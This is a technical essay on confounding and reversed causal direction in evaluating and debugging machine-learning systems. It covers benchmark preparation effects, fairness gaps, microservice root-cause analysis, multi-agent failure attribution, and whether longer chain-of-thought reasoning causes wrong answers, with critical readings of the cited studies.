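Unicorn was less dominant at identifying root causes. The paper claims that Unicorn beat the other methods in all cases, but on energy faults in BERT, a language model, it scored 66 for accuracy and BugDoc scored 72. The accuracy score also weights each root cause by its effect in a causal model that the researchers treat as the truth, which may favour a causal method. The improvements in latency and energy don't have this problem because they were measured directly.

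One case came from a developer who moved a scene-detection program to a faster Jetson board and saw its speed fall from 17 frames per second to 4. The researchers compared Unicorn's repair with advice from Nvidia's forum, with BugDoc and with SMAC, a tool that searches for the best configuration:

| Repair | Frames per second | Time to find it |
|---|---|---|
| BugDoc | 21 | 4 hours |
| Nvidia forum | 23 | 2 days |
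| SMAC | 24 | 4 hours |
| Unicorn | 28 | 22 minutes |

BugDoc and SMAC also changed several settings unrelated to the fault. Unicorn found that the largest effect came from a compiler option that acted through context switches, which occur when a processor moves from one task to another. Context switches were therefore a mediator, and holding them fixed could have hidden the option's role in the fault.

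The rank correlations described earlier are weak evidence for the paper's claim that causal models carry over to new hardware, but a more direct test is more persuasive. The researchers took a causal model learned on one Jetson device, added 25 measurements from another, and used it to repair energy faults in an image classifier on the second device. This took about 20 minutes, and the improvement was 8 points greater than BugDoc achieved in four hours starting from scratch. The test covered only one system and one pair of devices. Iqbal and colleagues also acknowledge that unmeasured confounders can lead Unicorn to report spurious root causes or recommend the wrong repair.

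### Newer models and preparation for the test

Confounding also affects comparisons between language models. Newer models often score higher on benchmarks than older ones trained with the same amount of computation. This may reflect better training methods, but developers have also begun to prepare models for the kinds of task that appear in benchmarks. They may add question-and-answer text to the training data or choose the mixture of data that gives the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They consider it legitimate, unlike training on the test questions themselves.

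They evaluated 56 base models, which had not yet had the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot. The models dated from 2021 to 2024 and had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. The researchers divided them at November 2023, because technical reports began to mention such preparation around then, and fitted this equation:

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + noise

A is a model's accuracy, C is the amount of computation used to train it, and r is the score from random guessing. c marks the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and α is how fast they improve from there. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal computation. This advantage was 7.3 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19.1 points on GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

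The adjustment formula could not be used here, because developers rarely publish their training data and nobody knows how much preparation each model had. The researchers instead equalized preparation by giving every model the same extra training, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before the MMLU test and about 600,000 mathematics problems before GSM8K. The older models gained more from this, and θ fell to 0.5 points on both tests, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

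It seems unlikely that the extra training simply erased all differences between models, since accuracy still rose steeply with computation afterwards. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also created the confounding deliberately, by taking older models and giving task training to a copy of each. The trained copies led the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, much like the lead of the newer models. Further training for both groups reduced the gap to 0.6 points on each test.

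Another experiment changed the format of the questions. The usual method for the benchmarks ARC and HellaSwag takes the answer the model rates most probable, without showing it the list of options. Newer models had no clear advantage under this method. When the researchers listed the options and had the models pick one, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. On MMLU itself, removing the list cut their lead from 6.8 points to 0.8. The newer models had probably become better at multiple choice rather than more knowledgeable. Memorizing MMLU's questions would not explain their advantage on the reformatted ARC and HellaSwag.

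Whether to adjust for preparation depends on what someone wants to know. For a researcher who asks whether newer training methods produce better models in general, the graph is:

newer methods ← release date → preparation → score

Release date is a confounder, and equalizing preparation blocks the path from it to the score. But for a company that wants to use a model as released, preparation is part of why a newer model is better at the task, so equalizing it would hide a real advantage.

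Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's own training data and compared the resulting rankings. On average, two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 76% of the time before this fine-tuning and 88% of the time after it. The paper reports this as a rise in Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings, from 0.52 to 0.76. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, so neither study shows how much preparation affects comparisons between the largest current models.

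### Accuracy gaps between demographic groups

Teams often check a model's fairness by comparing its accuracy across demographic groups. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model, trained on representative data, will generally perform unequally if the groups differ in ways that affect prediction.

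Suppose a diagnostic model is right about 90% of clear-cut cases and 60% of borderline ones, regardless of the patient's group. If 80% of group A's cases are clear-cut but only 40% of group B's are, the model's accuracy is 84% for A and 72% for B. Pfohl and colleagues propose a weighted comparison to detect gaps caused by a difference in case mix. In this example, it reweights the whole population so that 40% of cases are clear-cut, as in group B. The reweighted accuracy is 72%, the same as group B's, so the mix of cases explains the gap.

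The right variable to match on depends on the causal graph. For a model that doesn't take group membership as an input, the paper gives these results:

| How the groups differ | What explains the gap |
|---|---|
| They have different features, but the same features imply the same risk | The features |
| The outcome is more common in one group, but produces the same features in both | The outcome |
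| The same features imply different risks, for any other reason | Neither one alone |

Matching on the wrong variable can leave a gap that leads a team to look for a fault that doesn't exist. If a model uses group membership and predicts as well as possible, differences in predicted risk explain the gap in every row of the table.

Simulations largely agreed with these predictions. The researchers also tried the method on US census data, comparing racial and ethnic groups. When a model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, differences in features accounted for much of the gaps between groups. When it predicted who had public health insurance, features generally didn't explain the gaps, and adding each person's group as an input improved predictions for nearly every group. This suggests that the features lacked something relevant to insurance that varied between groups. Nobody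 knows the true causal graph for these data, so the result can only suggest where to look for the cause.

A gap explained by the mix of cases may still reflect a fault. The diagnostic model might do badly on borderline cases because its training data contained too few of them, and that would hurt group B most. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish a poorly fitted model from one that faces harder cases, and they recommend using it alongside the ordinary comparison. The mix of cases can also be a mediator. If group B's hospital has older scanners that make clear-cut cases borderline, matching on the mix of cases hides a cause that the hospital could remove.

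If both a patient's illness and their group affect whether they enter the data, selection can also cause a model to misjudge risk in the wider population, even when it fits the data perfectly. The team can't detect this from the data alone, so they need to know how patients came to be included.

### Confounders that nobody recorded

A team can adjust only for confounders it has measured. Siebert gives developer experience as an example of one that is hard to measure, and others may be unknown. Adjusting for a measured confounder can also leave some confounding behind if its categories are crude. In the chat assistant's logs, every request after the tenth message counts as hard. If the router sends the longest sessions to the new version, the new version's hard requests are harder than the old version's.

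Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. For a variable that each request either has or lacks, the calculation is simple if the variable affects both versions equally:

bias = difference in how common it is × its effect on accuracy

Hard requests made up 90% of the new version's traffic and 10% of the old version's, a difference of 80 percentage points. They lowered accuracy by an average of 39 points. Difficulty therefore biased the comparison by 0.8 × 39 = 31.2 points, which is the difference between the new version's raw deficit of 27.2 points and its adjusted lead of 4.

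Suppose the logs don't record whether a customer wrote in a second language, and that doing so lowers accuracy by 20 points. If such customers were 20 percentage points more common among the old version's requests, at each level of difficulty, the bias would be 4 points, enough to erase the new version's lead. An imbalance like that is plausible, so the lead is fragile. A 27-point difference in accuracy is much harder to explain this way, because even a variable present in all of one version's requests and none of the other's would have to change accuracy by 27 points.

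The statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues used a similar argument about smoking in 1959. If smokers had nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers only because of some hidden trait, that trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Such calculations show how strong a single confounder would have to be, but not how likely it is to exist, and several weaker confounders can together produce the same association.

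Siebert mentions placebo tests, which replace the suspected cause with something that should have no effect. For example, if a team shuffles the version labels at random and repeats the analysis, the estimated difference should be close to zero. This can expose a mistake in the analysis, but it can't detect a hidden confounder because shuffling also breaks any link between the confounder and the version.

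A more informative check is to keep the real labels and compare an outcome that the version could not have affected, such as spelling mistakes in a customer's first message, sent before the assistant replied. If the two versions' customers still differ in spelling after the team adjusts for difficulty, they differ in some way other than difficulty. If their spelling doesn't differ, a hidden confounder is still possible, but probably not one closely related to how people write.

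## Reversed direction: when the symptom is taken for the cause

Suppose the support company's web application sends each ticket to a model server and tries again when an attempt fails. One afternoon, failures and retries both rise sharply. Someone suspects that the retries are causing the failures and proposes turning them off. But the application retries only after a failure:

fault → failed attempts → retries

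Suppose the fault makes each attempt fail with probability 20%, independently of the others. Out of 1,000 tickets, 200 fail at the first attempt. The application retries those once and 40 fail again, so 40 customers see an error. If the team turns retries off, the retry count falls to zero, but the fault remains and all 200 customers see an error, five times as many as before.

Blaming the retries was a causal direction error.

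### Why a correlation cannot show direction

Let X and Y be two measurements with normal (Gaussian) distributions, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let their correlation be 0.6. A system could produce them in either of these ways:

- X → Y: X takes a random value, and then Y = 0.6X + 0.8N.
- Y → X: Y takes a random value, and then X = 0.6Y + 0.8M.

N and M are independent noise, also with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The factor 0.8 keeps the total variance at 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. In both cases, the probability density of a pair of values (x, y) is proportional to

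exp(−(x² − 1.2xy + y²) / 1.28)

Swapping x and y leaves this formula unchanged, so any set of data is exactly as probable under X → Y as under Y → X. More measurements would therefore not reveal the causal direction. A regression would not reveal it either, because the slope is 0.6 whether the analyst predicts Y from X or X from Y.

The two systems differ only when someone intervenes. If an engineer raises X by 1, Y rises by 0.6 on average under X → Y but does not change under Y → X, because there X plays no part in determining Y. A team that changes X expecting Y to improve by 0.6 may therefore see no improvement.

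### What can break the tie

Intervening is the most direct way to tell the cause from the symptom. The team could turn off retries for a random tenth of the tickets and check whether their first attempts fail less often. But if all the tickets share one server, retries from the other nine tenths would still keep it busy, and the test could miss real harm from retries. An intervention can also look like a repair when it only removes a symptom. For example, raising the application's time limit from 2 seconds to 10 would reduce timeout errors, but the server would be as slow as before.

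Time order helps identify the cause because an effect can't come before it, but logs can record the effect first. Suppose the application gives up after 2 seconds and records a timeout, while the server records a slow request only when it finishes, after 5 seconds. The symptom then appears in the logs 3 seconds before the fault. Unsynchronized clocks on different machines can also reverse the order in the logs. Time order is also misleading when people act on forecasts. If a company adds servers at 8:50 for the 9:00 rush, the number of servers rises before the traffic they were added to handle.

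Granger causality, a common statistical test, relies on time order. X counts as a cause of Y if past values of X improve predictions of Y made from Y's own past. X can pass this test without affecting Y if a common cause affects X first. For example, a memory leak might slow a small service within a minute and a large one after ten minutes, although neither service affects the other.

Assumptions about noise can sometimes let an analyst infer causal direction without experiments or timing. Suppose X and N are independently −1 or 1 with equal probability, and Y = X + N. If an analyst predicts Y from X, the error is N, and its size is the same for every X. The best straight line for predicting X from Y is X = Y/2, which is exact when Y is −2 or 2 but off by 1 when Y is 0. This uneven error is a sign that X causes Y. LiNGAM, a method for inferring causal graphs, uses this idea. It assumes straight-line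 relationships, no loops, no hidden confounders and non-Gaussian noise. With Gaussian noise, the errors look the same in both directions.

Measuring a third variable, Z, can also help determine causal direction. If X and Y are independent overall but become dependent among cases with the same value of Z, then Z is probably a collider, with arrows pointing into it from both X and Y. The PC algorithm uses such patterns to infer the direction of arrows. But the chain X → Z → Y produces the same pattern of independence as the reversed chain X ← Z ← Y, so the direction of many arrows remains unknown.

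Methods for inferring causal graphs have a poor record on performance data. Pham (2026), in *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems*, tested nine of them on synthetic data and on three microservice systems (applications made of many small services that call one another). All the common methods had trouble with the direction of arrows and with large graphs. Tuning their settings helped on small graphs but not on large ones.

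A wrong causal graph may be worse than no graph. Pham compared several tools for finding the faulty component in ten real failures at an internet provider. BARO, which ranks components by how much their measurements changed, without a causal graph, put the true root cause first in seven cases. CIRCA and RCD inferred causal graphs from the measurements; CIRCA put the true cause first in two cases and RCD in one. The sample is small and Pham helped develop BARO, but the gap is large.

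### Callers and callees

Engineers often know which service calls which, in which case they don't have to infer every causal direction from measurements. In a request–response system, a caller waits for the service it calls (the callee), so a slow callee makes the caller slow too. The delay spreads from callee to caller, opposite to the direction of the call.

Suppose the web application calls a ticket router, which calls the model server. A fault then adds 800 milliseconds to the model server's work:

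| | Own time before | Total time before | Own time during fault | Total time during fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web application | 30 ms | 200 ms | 30 ms | 1,000 ms |
| Ticket router | 20 ms | 170 ms | 20 ms | 970 ms |
| Model server | 150 ms | 150 ms | 950 ms | 950 ms |

All three total times rise by 800 ms and correlate strongly with the customer's wait. The web application has the longest total time, so an engineer who sorts by that column will start with the service furthest from the fault. Sorting by the time each service spends on its own work would point the engineer to the model server.

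*TRACEDIAG* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined 12 incidents in the Microsoft Exchange email system for which engineers had already found the root causes. On average, an incident involved 549 components, including 3 root causes and 16 others that were affected because they called a root cause directly or through other services. The average correlation with the delay that users experienced was 0.598 for root causes and 0.526 for affected components, a gap too small to be much use for telling a cause from a symptom.

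Ding and colleagues report that only 7.1% of the components with the highest correlation were root causes. The exact figure is hard to interpret because they don't explain how many components they counted, and 7.1% is one in 14, which doesn't fit one component from each of 12 incidents.

Their anomaly detector did better, flagging 90% of root causes and 37% of affected components. But because affected components are more numerous, at those rates it would flag about 3 root causes and 6 affected components in the average incident. A component's own time was also informative. On average, a root cause's own time exceeded that of 96% of components, but with 549 components, about 22 would still have longer times.

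Ding and colleagues' tool, TraceDiag, first removes components that seem irrelevant. It then reverses the direction of the calls to obtain a causal graph, so that the causes of a service's delay include the services it calls. For each service, it checks whether the relationship between its delay and the delays of the services it calls has changed since before the incident. In the example above, the router still takes 20 ms longer than the model server, as it always did, so only the model server's behaviour has changed. The tool then uses Shapley values to divide the overall slowdown among the services. Ding and colleagues used three incidents to train the part that removes components and kept only nine for testing.

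Reversing the arrows in a call graph gives the right causal graph only for delays that occur because a caller is waiting for the service it called. If the web application suddenly sends ten times as many requests, it can overload the model server, and causation then runs in the same direction as the call. Two services that never call each other can also slow each other down if they share a machine.

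The record of calls may also be incomplete. *TORAI* (Pham, Ha and colleagues, 2026) describes "blind spots", services that do not record the calls they handle, perhaps because they are closed-source. Its tool therefore works without a call graph. It groups services by the severity of their symptoms and then looks for causes within each group. On the same ten failures at the internet provider, the tool always ranked the root cause among its top three candidates, but ranked it first in only six cases.

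### Blame in teams of language model agents

Errors can pass in either direction between components, since a caller can send a bad request and a callee can return a bad reply. Both happen in multi-agent systems, where several language models share a task. One agent might plan the work, another search the web and a third write the answer. If the planner mistakenly asks for last year's refund policy, the searcher finds the wrong page and the writer gives a wrong answer. The failure appears in the writer's message, although the writer may have worked correctly.

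Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* that existing diagnostic methods often attribute the failure to the last agent in this way. In their example, an agent reports "no results found" after an earlier agent wrote too narrow a search query. They don't count how often this happens. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of multi-agent systems, that an invented fact or misrouted message can spread through many rounds and hide where the trouble began.

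The main benchmark for this problem is Who&When, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built from 184 failed runs of 127 systems. An algorithm assembled most of these teams of agents, and their runs average about nine steps. The other 58 runs come from one hand-built system and average about 52 steps. For each failure, experts marked the responsible agent and the "decisive error", which the benchmark defines by an intervention. A mistake at step t is decisive if

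Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

where Z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts.

The definition is flawed because it keeps the steps before t unchanged but adjusts the later ones "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, it implies that correcting the first mistake would always produce a success, because every later step would be right as well. The earliest decisive error would then be the first mistake, however trivial. The experts instead looked for serious mistakes, and they did so by reading the logs, not by replaying the runs with a step corrected. They spent 84 hours on the task and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Even a perfect method might therefore disagree with some of their labels.

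Zhang and colleagues had language models read the logs and find the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent that made the error and 14.2% for naming the step where it occurred.

### A causal graph with its arrows reversed

Ma and colleagues claim up to 36.2% accuracy in finding the step that caused a failure, and credit part of this to a principle they call "performance causal inversion". They draw a data flow graph with an arrow from step i to step j if j takes the output of i as input. They then reverse every arrow and claim that the reversed arrows point from causes of good or bad performance to their effects.

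Their own example contradicts this. An upstream agent collects data and passes it to a downstream agent for analysis. The data are incomplete, so the analysis fails. Ma and colleagues say, correctly, that the first agent's performance determines the second's:

data collection → analysis

The data flow in the same direction, from collection to analysis. If causation ran the other way, the analysis would be a cause of the data collection, so fixing the analyst would improve the data and fixing the collector would not improve the analysis.

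The principle may come from a confusion with delays. In a request–response system, it is right to reverse the calls, but the reply carries both data and delay from callee to caller, so reversing the flow of the reply would give the wrong graph. Another possible source of confusion is that engineers work backwards when they trace a failure to its origin, even though the errors spread forwards.

The experiments don't adequately support the principle. Removing the inversion from the system lowered its accuracy in finding the step from 36.2% to 28.1%, but the test used only 10% of the failures, or about 18 runs. If the split was proportional, about 13 of these came from the algorithm-assembled teams, the group that both figures describe. Each run would then account for 7.7 points, so the 8.1-point drop is a difference of about one run, and the standard error of the 36.2% would be about 13 points.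 On the hand-built system, accuracy was 18.2%. The paper also claims that its method beat every baseline on every measure, but the method scored 48.5% for naming the agent in the algorithm-assembled teams, below the 54.3% of a language model given the whole log.

A repair experiment gives the method better support. Ma and colleagues took 50 failed runs, had GPT-4o rewrite the step their method identified as the cause, and reran the task from there. The success rate was 37.8%, compared with 15.4% without a repair and 18.3% after a random change. The diagnoses evidently contained useful information, but the experiment didn't compare these repairs with ones based on an ordinary language model's diagnosis, so it can't show that the causal graph was responsible for the improvement.

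Later methods have achieved higher scores without reversing the data flow. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, draw arrows only from earlier steps to later ones. Their system asks a language model whether the later step would have happened without the earlier one, and whether the earlier one was enough to bring it about. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, start from the final answer and follow handoffs and repeated pieces of text back to the steps that produced it. The table gives each method's best accuracy in finding the step with any language model:

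| Method | Algorithm-assembled teams | Hand-built system |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Ma and colleagues | 36.2% | 18.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | 53.2% | 24.1% |
| Luo and colleagues | 54.8% | 32.8% |

The methods used different language models, so the rows are not a fair comparison. When Luo and colleagues reran DCFA with two newer models, it reached only 40.5% and 43.7% on the algorithm-assembled teams. In the same study, another method, RAFFLES, scored highest on the hand-built system, at 36.2%. Across both groups, CoLFA found the right step in 44.6% to 46.7% of runs, depending on the language model.

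The diagnostic model was also given the correct answer to the task in the tests that produced these scores. A team usually has that answer when it debugs on a test set, but not when users report problems. Luo and colleagues also tested 1,140 longer failures, averaging 156 steps, without supplying correct answers, and the best accuracy was 23.6%. They haven't yet tested whether correcting the steps that CoLFA identifies as the cause would repair the failures.

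Looking further upstream can also lead to the wrong step. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, the agents had to find a missing character in a computer program. A search agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the coordinating agent passed them on at step 9, and an assistant invented an answer from them at step 12. Wang and colleagues identify step 12 as the decisive error because their system estimated that correcting it would help most. An agent that receives incomplete information can ask for more, so the fault doesn't always lie with the agent that supplied it.

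### Features that are effects of the label

A model can learn to rely on a consequence of the thing it should detect. Suppose a hospital trains a model to recognize a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly in later images:

collapsed lung → diagnosis → chest drain → model's answer

Suppose a test set contains 100 patients with a collapsed lung, 80 of whom already have a chest drain. The model detects 76 of those 80 but only 6 of the 20 without a drain. Its overall detection rate is 82%, but it finds only 30% of the patients who still need a diagnosis. A team that looked only at the overall rate could release a model that mostly recognizes patients whom doctors are already treating.

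The association between the lung condition and the drain is causal, so it isn't spurious in the statistical sense. The drain is a problem because it appears after the diagnosis, not because it is an effect of the disease. The air around a collapsed lung is also an effect of the disease, but it is there before the diagnosis and is what a radiologist looks for.

Reversed direction can also affect a model that predicts the topic of support tickets. If the team exports its training data after the tickets are closed, each record may include the department that resolved the ticket. The model could use that field to predict the topic almost perfectly, but the field is empty when a new ticket arrives. To catch this, the team can check when each input got its value and remove any that would not exist at prediction time.

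### Feedback loops

Sometimes both directions are real. The engineer who blamed retries at the start was wrong about that system, but on a server near its limit, retries add work and can make other requests time out:

failed attempts → retries → server load → more failed attempts

Suppose a fault causes 100 failed attempts a minute, the application retries every one, and each retry leads on average to half a further failure. The total is then

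100 + 50 + 25 + … = 100 / (1 − 0.5) = 200 failed attempts a minute

Turning off retries would cut the number of failures from 200 to 100, which could easily convince the team that retries were the root cause. The original 100 failures would remain, whereas repairing the fault would remove all 200.

If each retry leads to one or more further failures, failures accumulate until something stops them, such as a cap on retries. The loop can then continue after the original fault has disappeared. For example, a brief network problem might set off enough retries to overload the server for an hour. Finding the network problem would help prevent the next incident, but to end this one the team has to reduce the retries or the load.

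Treating each moment's values as separate variables, as with the weekly ticket data, distinguishes the two causal directions only if the measurements are more frequent than the loop's cycles. If a failure causes a retry within a second and the monitoring software stores one average per minute, failures and retries will rise in the same minute, so the data won't show which came first.

A model can also influence the labels the team uses to judge it. Suppose the ticket model is right 85% of the time, and staff see its suggested topic before they record their own. If they overlook 40% of its mistakes, the records will agree with the model in 85% + 0.4 × 15% = 91% of cases. The team would overestimate the model's accuracy by 6 points, and a new version trained on these records would learn the overlooked mistakes as correct answers. To measure the true accuracy, staff could label a random sample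 of tickets without seeing the model's suggestions.

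## A hard case: why longer reasoning goes with wrong answers

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A chain can run to tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), and answers that follow longer chains tend to be less accurate. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) notes that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 is on average more accurate when it writes less. Several studies from 2025 found the same pattern in other models.

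An engineer who sees this correlation may want to make the model reason less. Companies do change such settings, as Anthropic did with its default reasoning effort. Whether less reasoning would help depends on the causal graph. Extra reasoning may do harm, for example if the model reconsiders a correct answer and replaces it:

length → wrong answer

Hard questions may need more reasoning and also be easier to get wrong:

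length ← difficulty → wrong answer

Or the model may make a mistake early on and keep writing because its attempts don't work out:

length ← early mistake → wrong answer

The mistake that leads to a wrong answer can also lengthen the reasoning, although the answer itself can't, because it comes afterward. Length would then be a symptom of the failure, like the web application's retries. Shortening the reasoning would improve accuracy only if length itself causes errors.

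### Comparing answers to the same question

There is some evidence that difficulty makes reasoning longer. Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, gave models puzzles that require tracking a changing state, such as whether a string of digits has contained an even or odd number of 1s so far. The reasoning length at which a model was most accurate rose with the number of steps in the puzzle (average correlation 0.80), but was only weakly related to the number of possible states (0.23).

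Models can also reason at length on easy problems. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained a small model from scratch on 500,000 mazes and the search steps that solve them. On new mazes of the same kind, the model wrote more when the search needed more steps. On mazes built in a very different way, this relationship disappeared. The model solved only 5 of 100 grids with no walls, which are easy, and on some of them it wrote until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens. Unfamiliar questions may therefore lead to both long reasoning and errors, even when they aren't hard.

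Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, removed both influences by comparing answers from the same model to the same question. They tested ten reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 300 competition mathematics questions from HARP and 198 science questions from GPQA-Diamond. Each model answered every question 16 times, producing a chain of thought, or trace, each time. This gave 4,800 mathematics traces and about 3,200 science traces per model.

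For attempt i at question q, let L be the length of the trace and let Y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The researchers subtracted each question's averages:

L′(i, q) = L(i, q) − average L for question q

Y′(i, q) = Y(i, q) − average Y for question q

They then calculated the correlation between L′ and Y′ over all attempts, except those at questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, because Y′ is zero for every attempt at those questions.

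Suppose a model answers an easy question ten times and a hard question ten times:

| | Length of five traces | Length of the other five | Correct at either length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 2,000 characters | 4,000 characters | 4 of 5 |
| Hard question | 8,000 characters | 10,000 characters | 1 of 5 |

Over all 20 traces, the correlation between length and correctness is −0.57, although longer traces did no worse on either question. After subtracting each question's averages, the correlation is zero. A question is equally difficult at every attempt, so difficulty can't explain why one attempt at it is longer or less accurate than another. Like the adjustment formula, the subtraction blocks the backdoor path through difficulty, but it doesn't require measuring difficulty.

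In the real data, the correlation remained negative for most models on both sets of questions, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. The pattern was clearest on the harder mathematics questions. On easier ones, longer traces were sometimes more accurate for some of the DeepSeek models.

The remaining link between longer reasoning and wrong answers may be modest. *Concise-9B* (2026) examined pairs of traces in which a model got the same hard problem right once and wrong once. The shorter trace was correct in 60% of 387 pairs.

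Subtracting a question's averages leaves in any differences between attempts at that question. Feng and colleagues generated most models' traces at four different settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. If a higher temperature makes traces both longer and less accurate, it still confounds the comparison after the subtraction. Early mistakes and length also vary between attempts, so this test doesn't rule out either as a cause of wrong answers.

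### The Failed-Step Fraction

Feng and colleagues suspected that length was a stand-in for failed attempts within a trace. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each trace into a diagram with one node per reasoning step and mark the steps that belonged to abandoned attempts. The Failed-Step Fraction is

failed steps / all steps

If 5 of a trace's 20 steps are in abandoned attempts, its fraction is 0.25. "Failed" here means abandoned, not incorrect, so a trace with a fraction of zero can still end in a wrong answer.

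A lower fraction correlated with correct answers for all ten models on both sets of questions, which was more consistent than the result for length. Claude's traces all came from one temperature, so temperature can't explain the correlation for Claude.

The researchers then ran two tests that they describe as causal. In one, they had each model answer every question 64 times and kept the answer whose trace had the lowest Failed-Step Fraction. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, this raised accuracy by roughly 5–13% compared with picking an answer at random. The error bars don't include the noise from having only 30 problems. The same method also helped every model on GPQA-Diamond. Choosing the shortest trace helped most models, but less.

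This test shows that the fraction predicts success, but not that failed steps cause errors, because choosing among finished traces doesn't change them. Suppose a model makes an early mistake in half its traces. Those traces are long and 10% of them are correct, while the rest are short and 90% are correct. A trace chosen at random is right 50% of the time, and the shortest of 64 traces is right about 90% of the time. But if length is only a symptom of the early mistake, making the model write less would leave its accuracy at 50%.

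Selection by length also failed badly on 180 other HARP questions, where choosing the shortest trace reduced the Qwen models' accuracy to zero. The shortest traces may have been empty or broken. This is more likely than Feng and colleagues' suggestion that Qwen had seen these questions in training, because memorized answers would usually be correct.

The other test did change the traces. The researchers took 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from OpenAI's GPT oss 120B, all on HARP questions. They cut each one off after a failed branch, meaning an abandoned attempt and the steps leading into it. They then had the model continue eight times from that point with the branch left in, eight times with it removed, and eight times with a short summary in its place. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the correct answer:

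| | Branch left in | Branch removed | Branch summarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT oss 120B, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT oss 120B, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing the failed branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. The question stayed the same, so its difficulty can't explain the gain. Compared with the selection test, this is much better evidence that failed branches can lead a model to a wrong answer.

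Removing a failed branch takes away both its content and its length, so this result does not show that length does the harm. The summaries help a little to separate the two. If length were the whole problem, replacing the branch with a short summary should always have achieved most of the gain from removing it. It did in three of the four comparisons, but for GPT oss 120B's first failed branch it achieved only 1.5 of the 8.4 points. A better control would replace the branch with equally long text that contains no failed attempt, or remove an equally long stretch of successful reasoning.

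The size of the gain is also uncertain because the researchers edited only traces that had ended in wrong answers. Such traces probably contain several kinds of misleading text, so deleting almost any part of one might help. In a trace that ends in a correct answer, an abandoned attempt may be useful because it rules out an approach that doesn't work.

### Mistakes that come before the extra text

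If an early mistake causes the extra length, most of the extra text should come after the mistake. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solving competition mathematics. They split its traces into steps and had Gemini 3 Pro judge whether each step was valid, with people checking some of the judgments. More than 85% of failures began in the first 30% of the trace. Wrong traces had many more steps than correct ones, and most of the additional steps came after the failure began.

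Text written after a mistake can't have caused it, so in most of these traces the extra length did not produce the original error, though it may have made recovery harder. The 85% figure depends partly on how much the model wrote after the mistake, since a mistake at step 10 falls within the first 30% of a 40-step trace but not of a 20-step one. This doesn't weaken the case much, because the early-mistake explanation predicts that the model will keep writing after a mistake.

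Zhu and colleagues also had the model continue several times from the last valid step before each failure. In more than 20% of the failed traces, at least one new continuation reached the correct answer, so those questions were not simply beyond the model's ability.

The study covers one small model, and another result complicates its finding. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to sort 8,230 responses to questions that combine images and text. When a model misread the image or lacked some piece of knowledge, its reasoning was about as long as in correct answers. Only reasoning failures went with much longer traces, and those failures usually occurred late in the trace. A mistake therefore doesn't always make a model write more, and probably does so only when it leads to a visible dead end.

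Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tested whether the length of a reasoning trace affects accuracy when the approach to the problem stays the same. They sampled many answers from 25 models and paired shorter traces with ones at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan for the same question. In ordinary samples from Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.252, but it was about zero when the plan was fixed. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the longer trace was 0.5 points less accurate for 13 reasoning models outside DeepSeek's distilled family and 1.9 points more accurate for the models in that family.

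These results are evidence against the simplest account of how length does harm, that every additional sentence adds a risk of error. But they can't rule out harm from switching plans. If extra reasoning leads a model to give up a good plan, the plan is a mediator, and comparing only traces with the same plan hides this harm.

Wang and Reid also gave six models short worked solutions padded with fluent text that contained no reasoning. The padding changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points. Every model scored 2 to 25 points higher with real reasoning of similar length than with the padding. The padded solutions were about 120 words long, so the experiment is weak evidence about traces of 10,000 words.

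### Forcing a model to reason more or less

The most direct way to test whether longer reasoning harms accuracy is to control its length. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a method for this called budget forcing. The software shortens the reasoning by inserting the marker that ends it, or lengthens it by blocking that marker and adding the word "Wait", after which the model continues. The model s1-32B became more accurate as budget forcing made it reason for longer.

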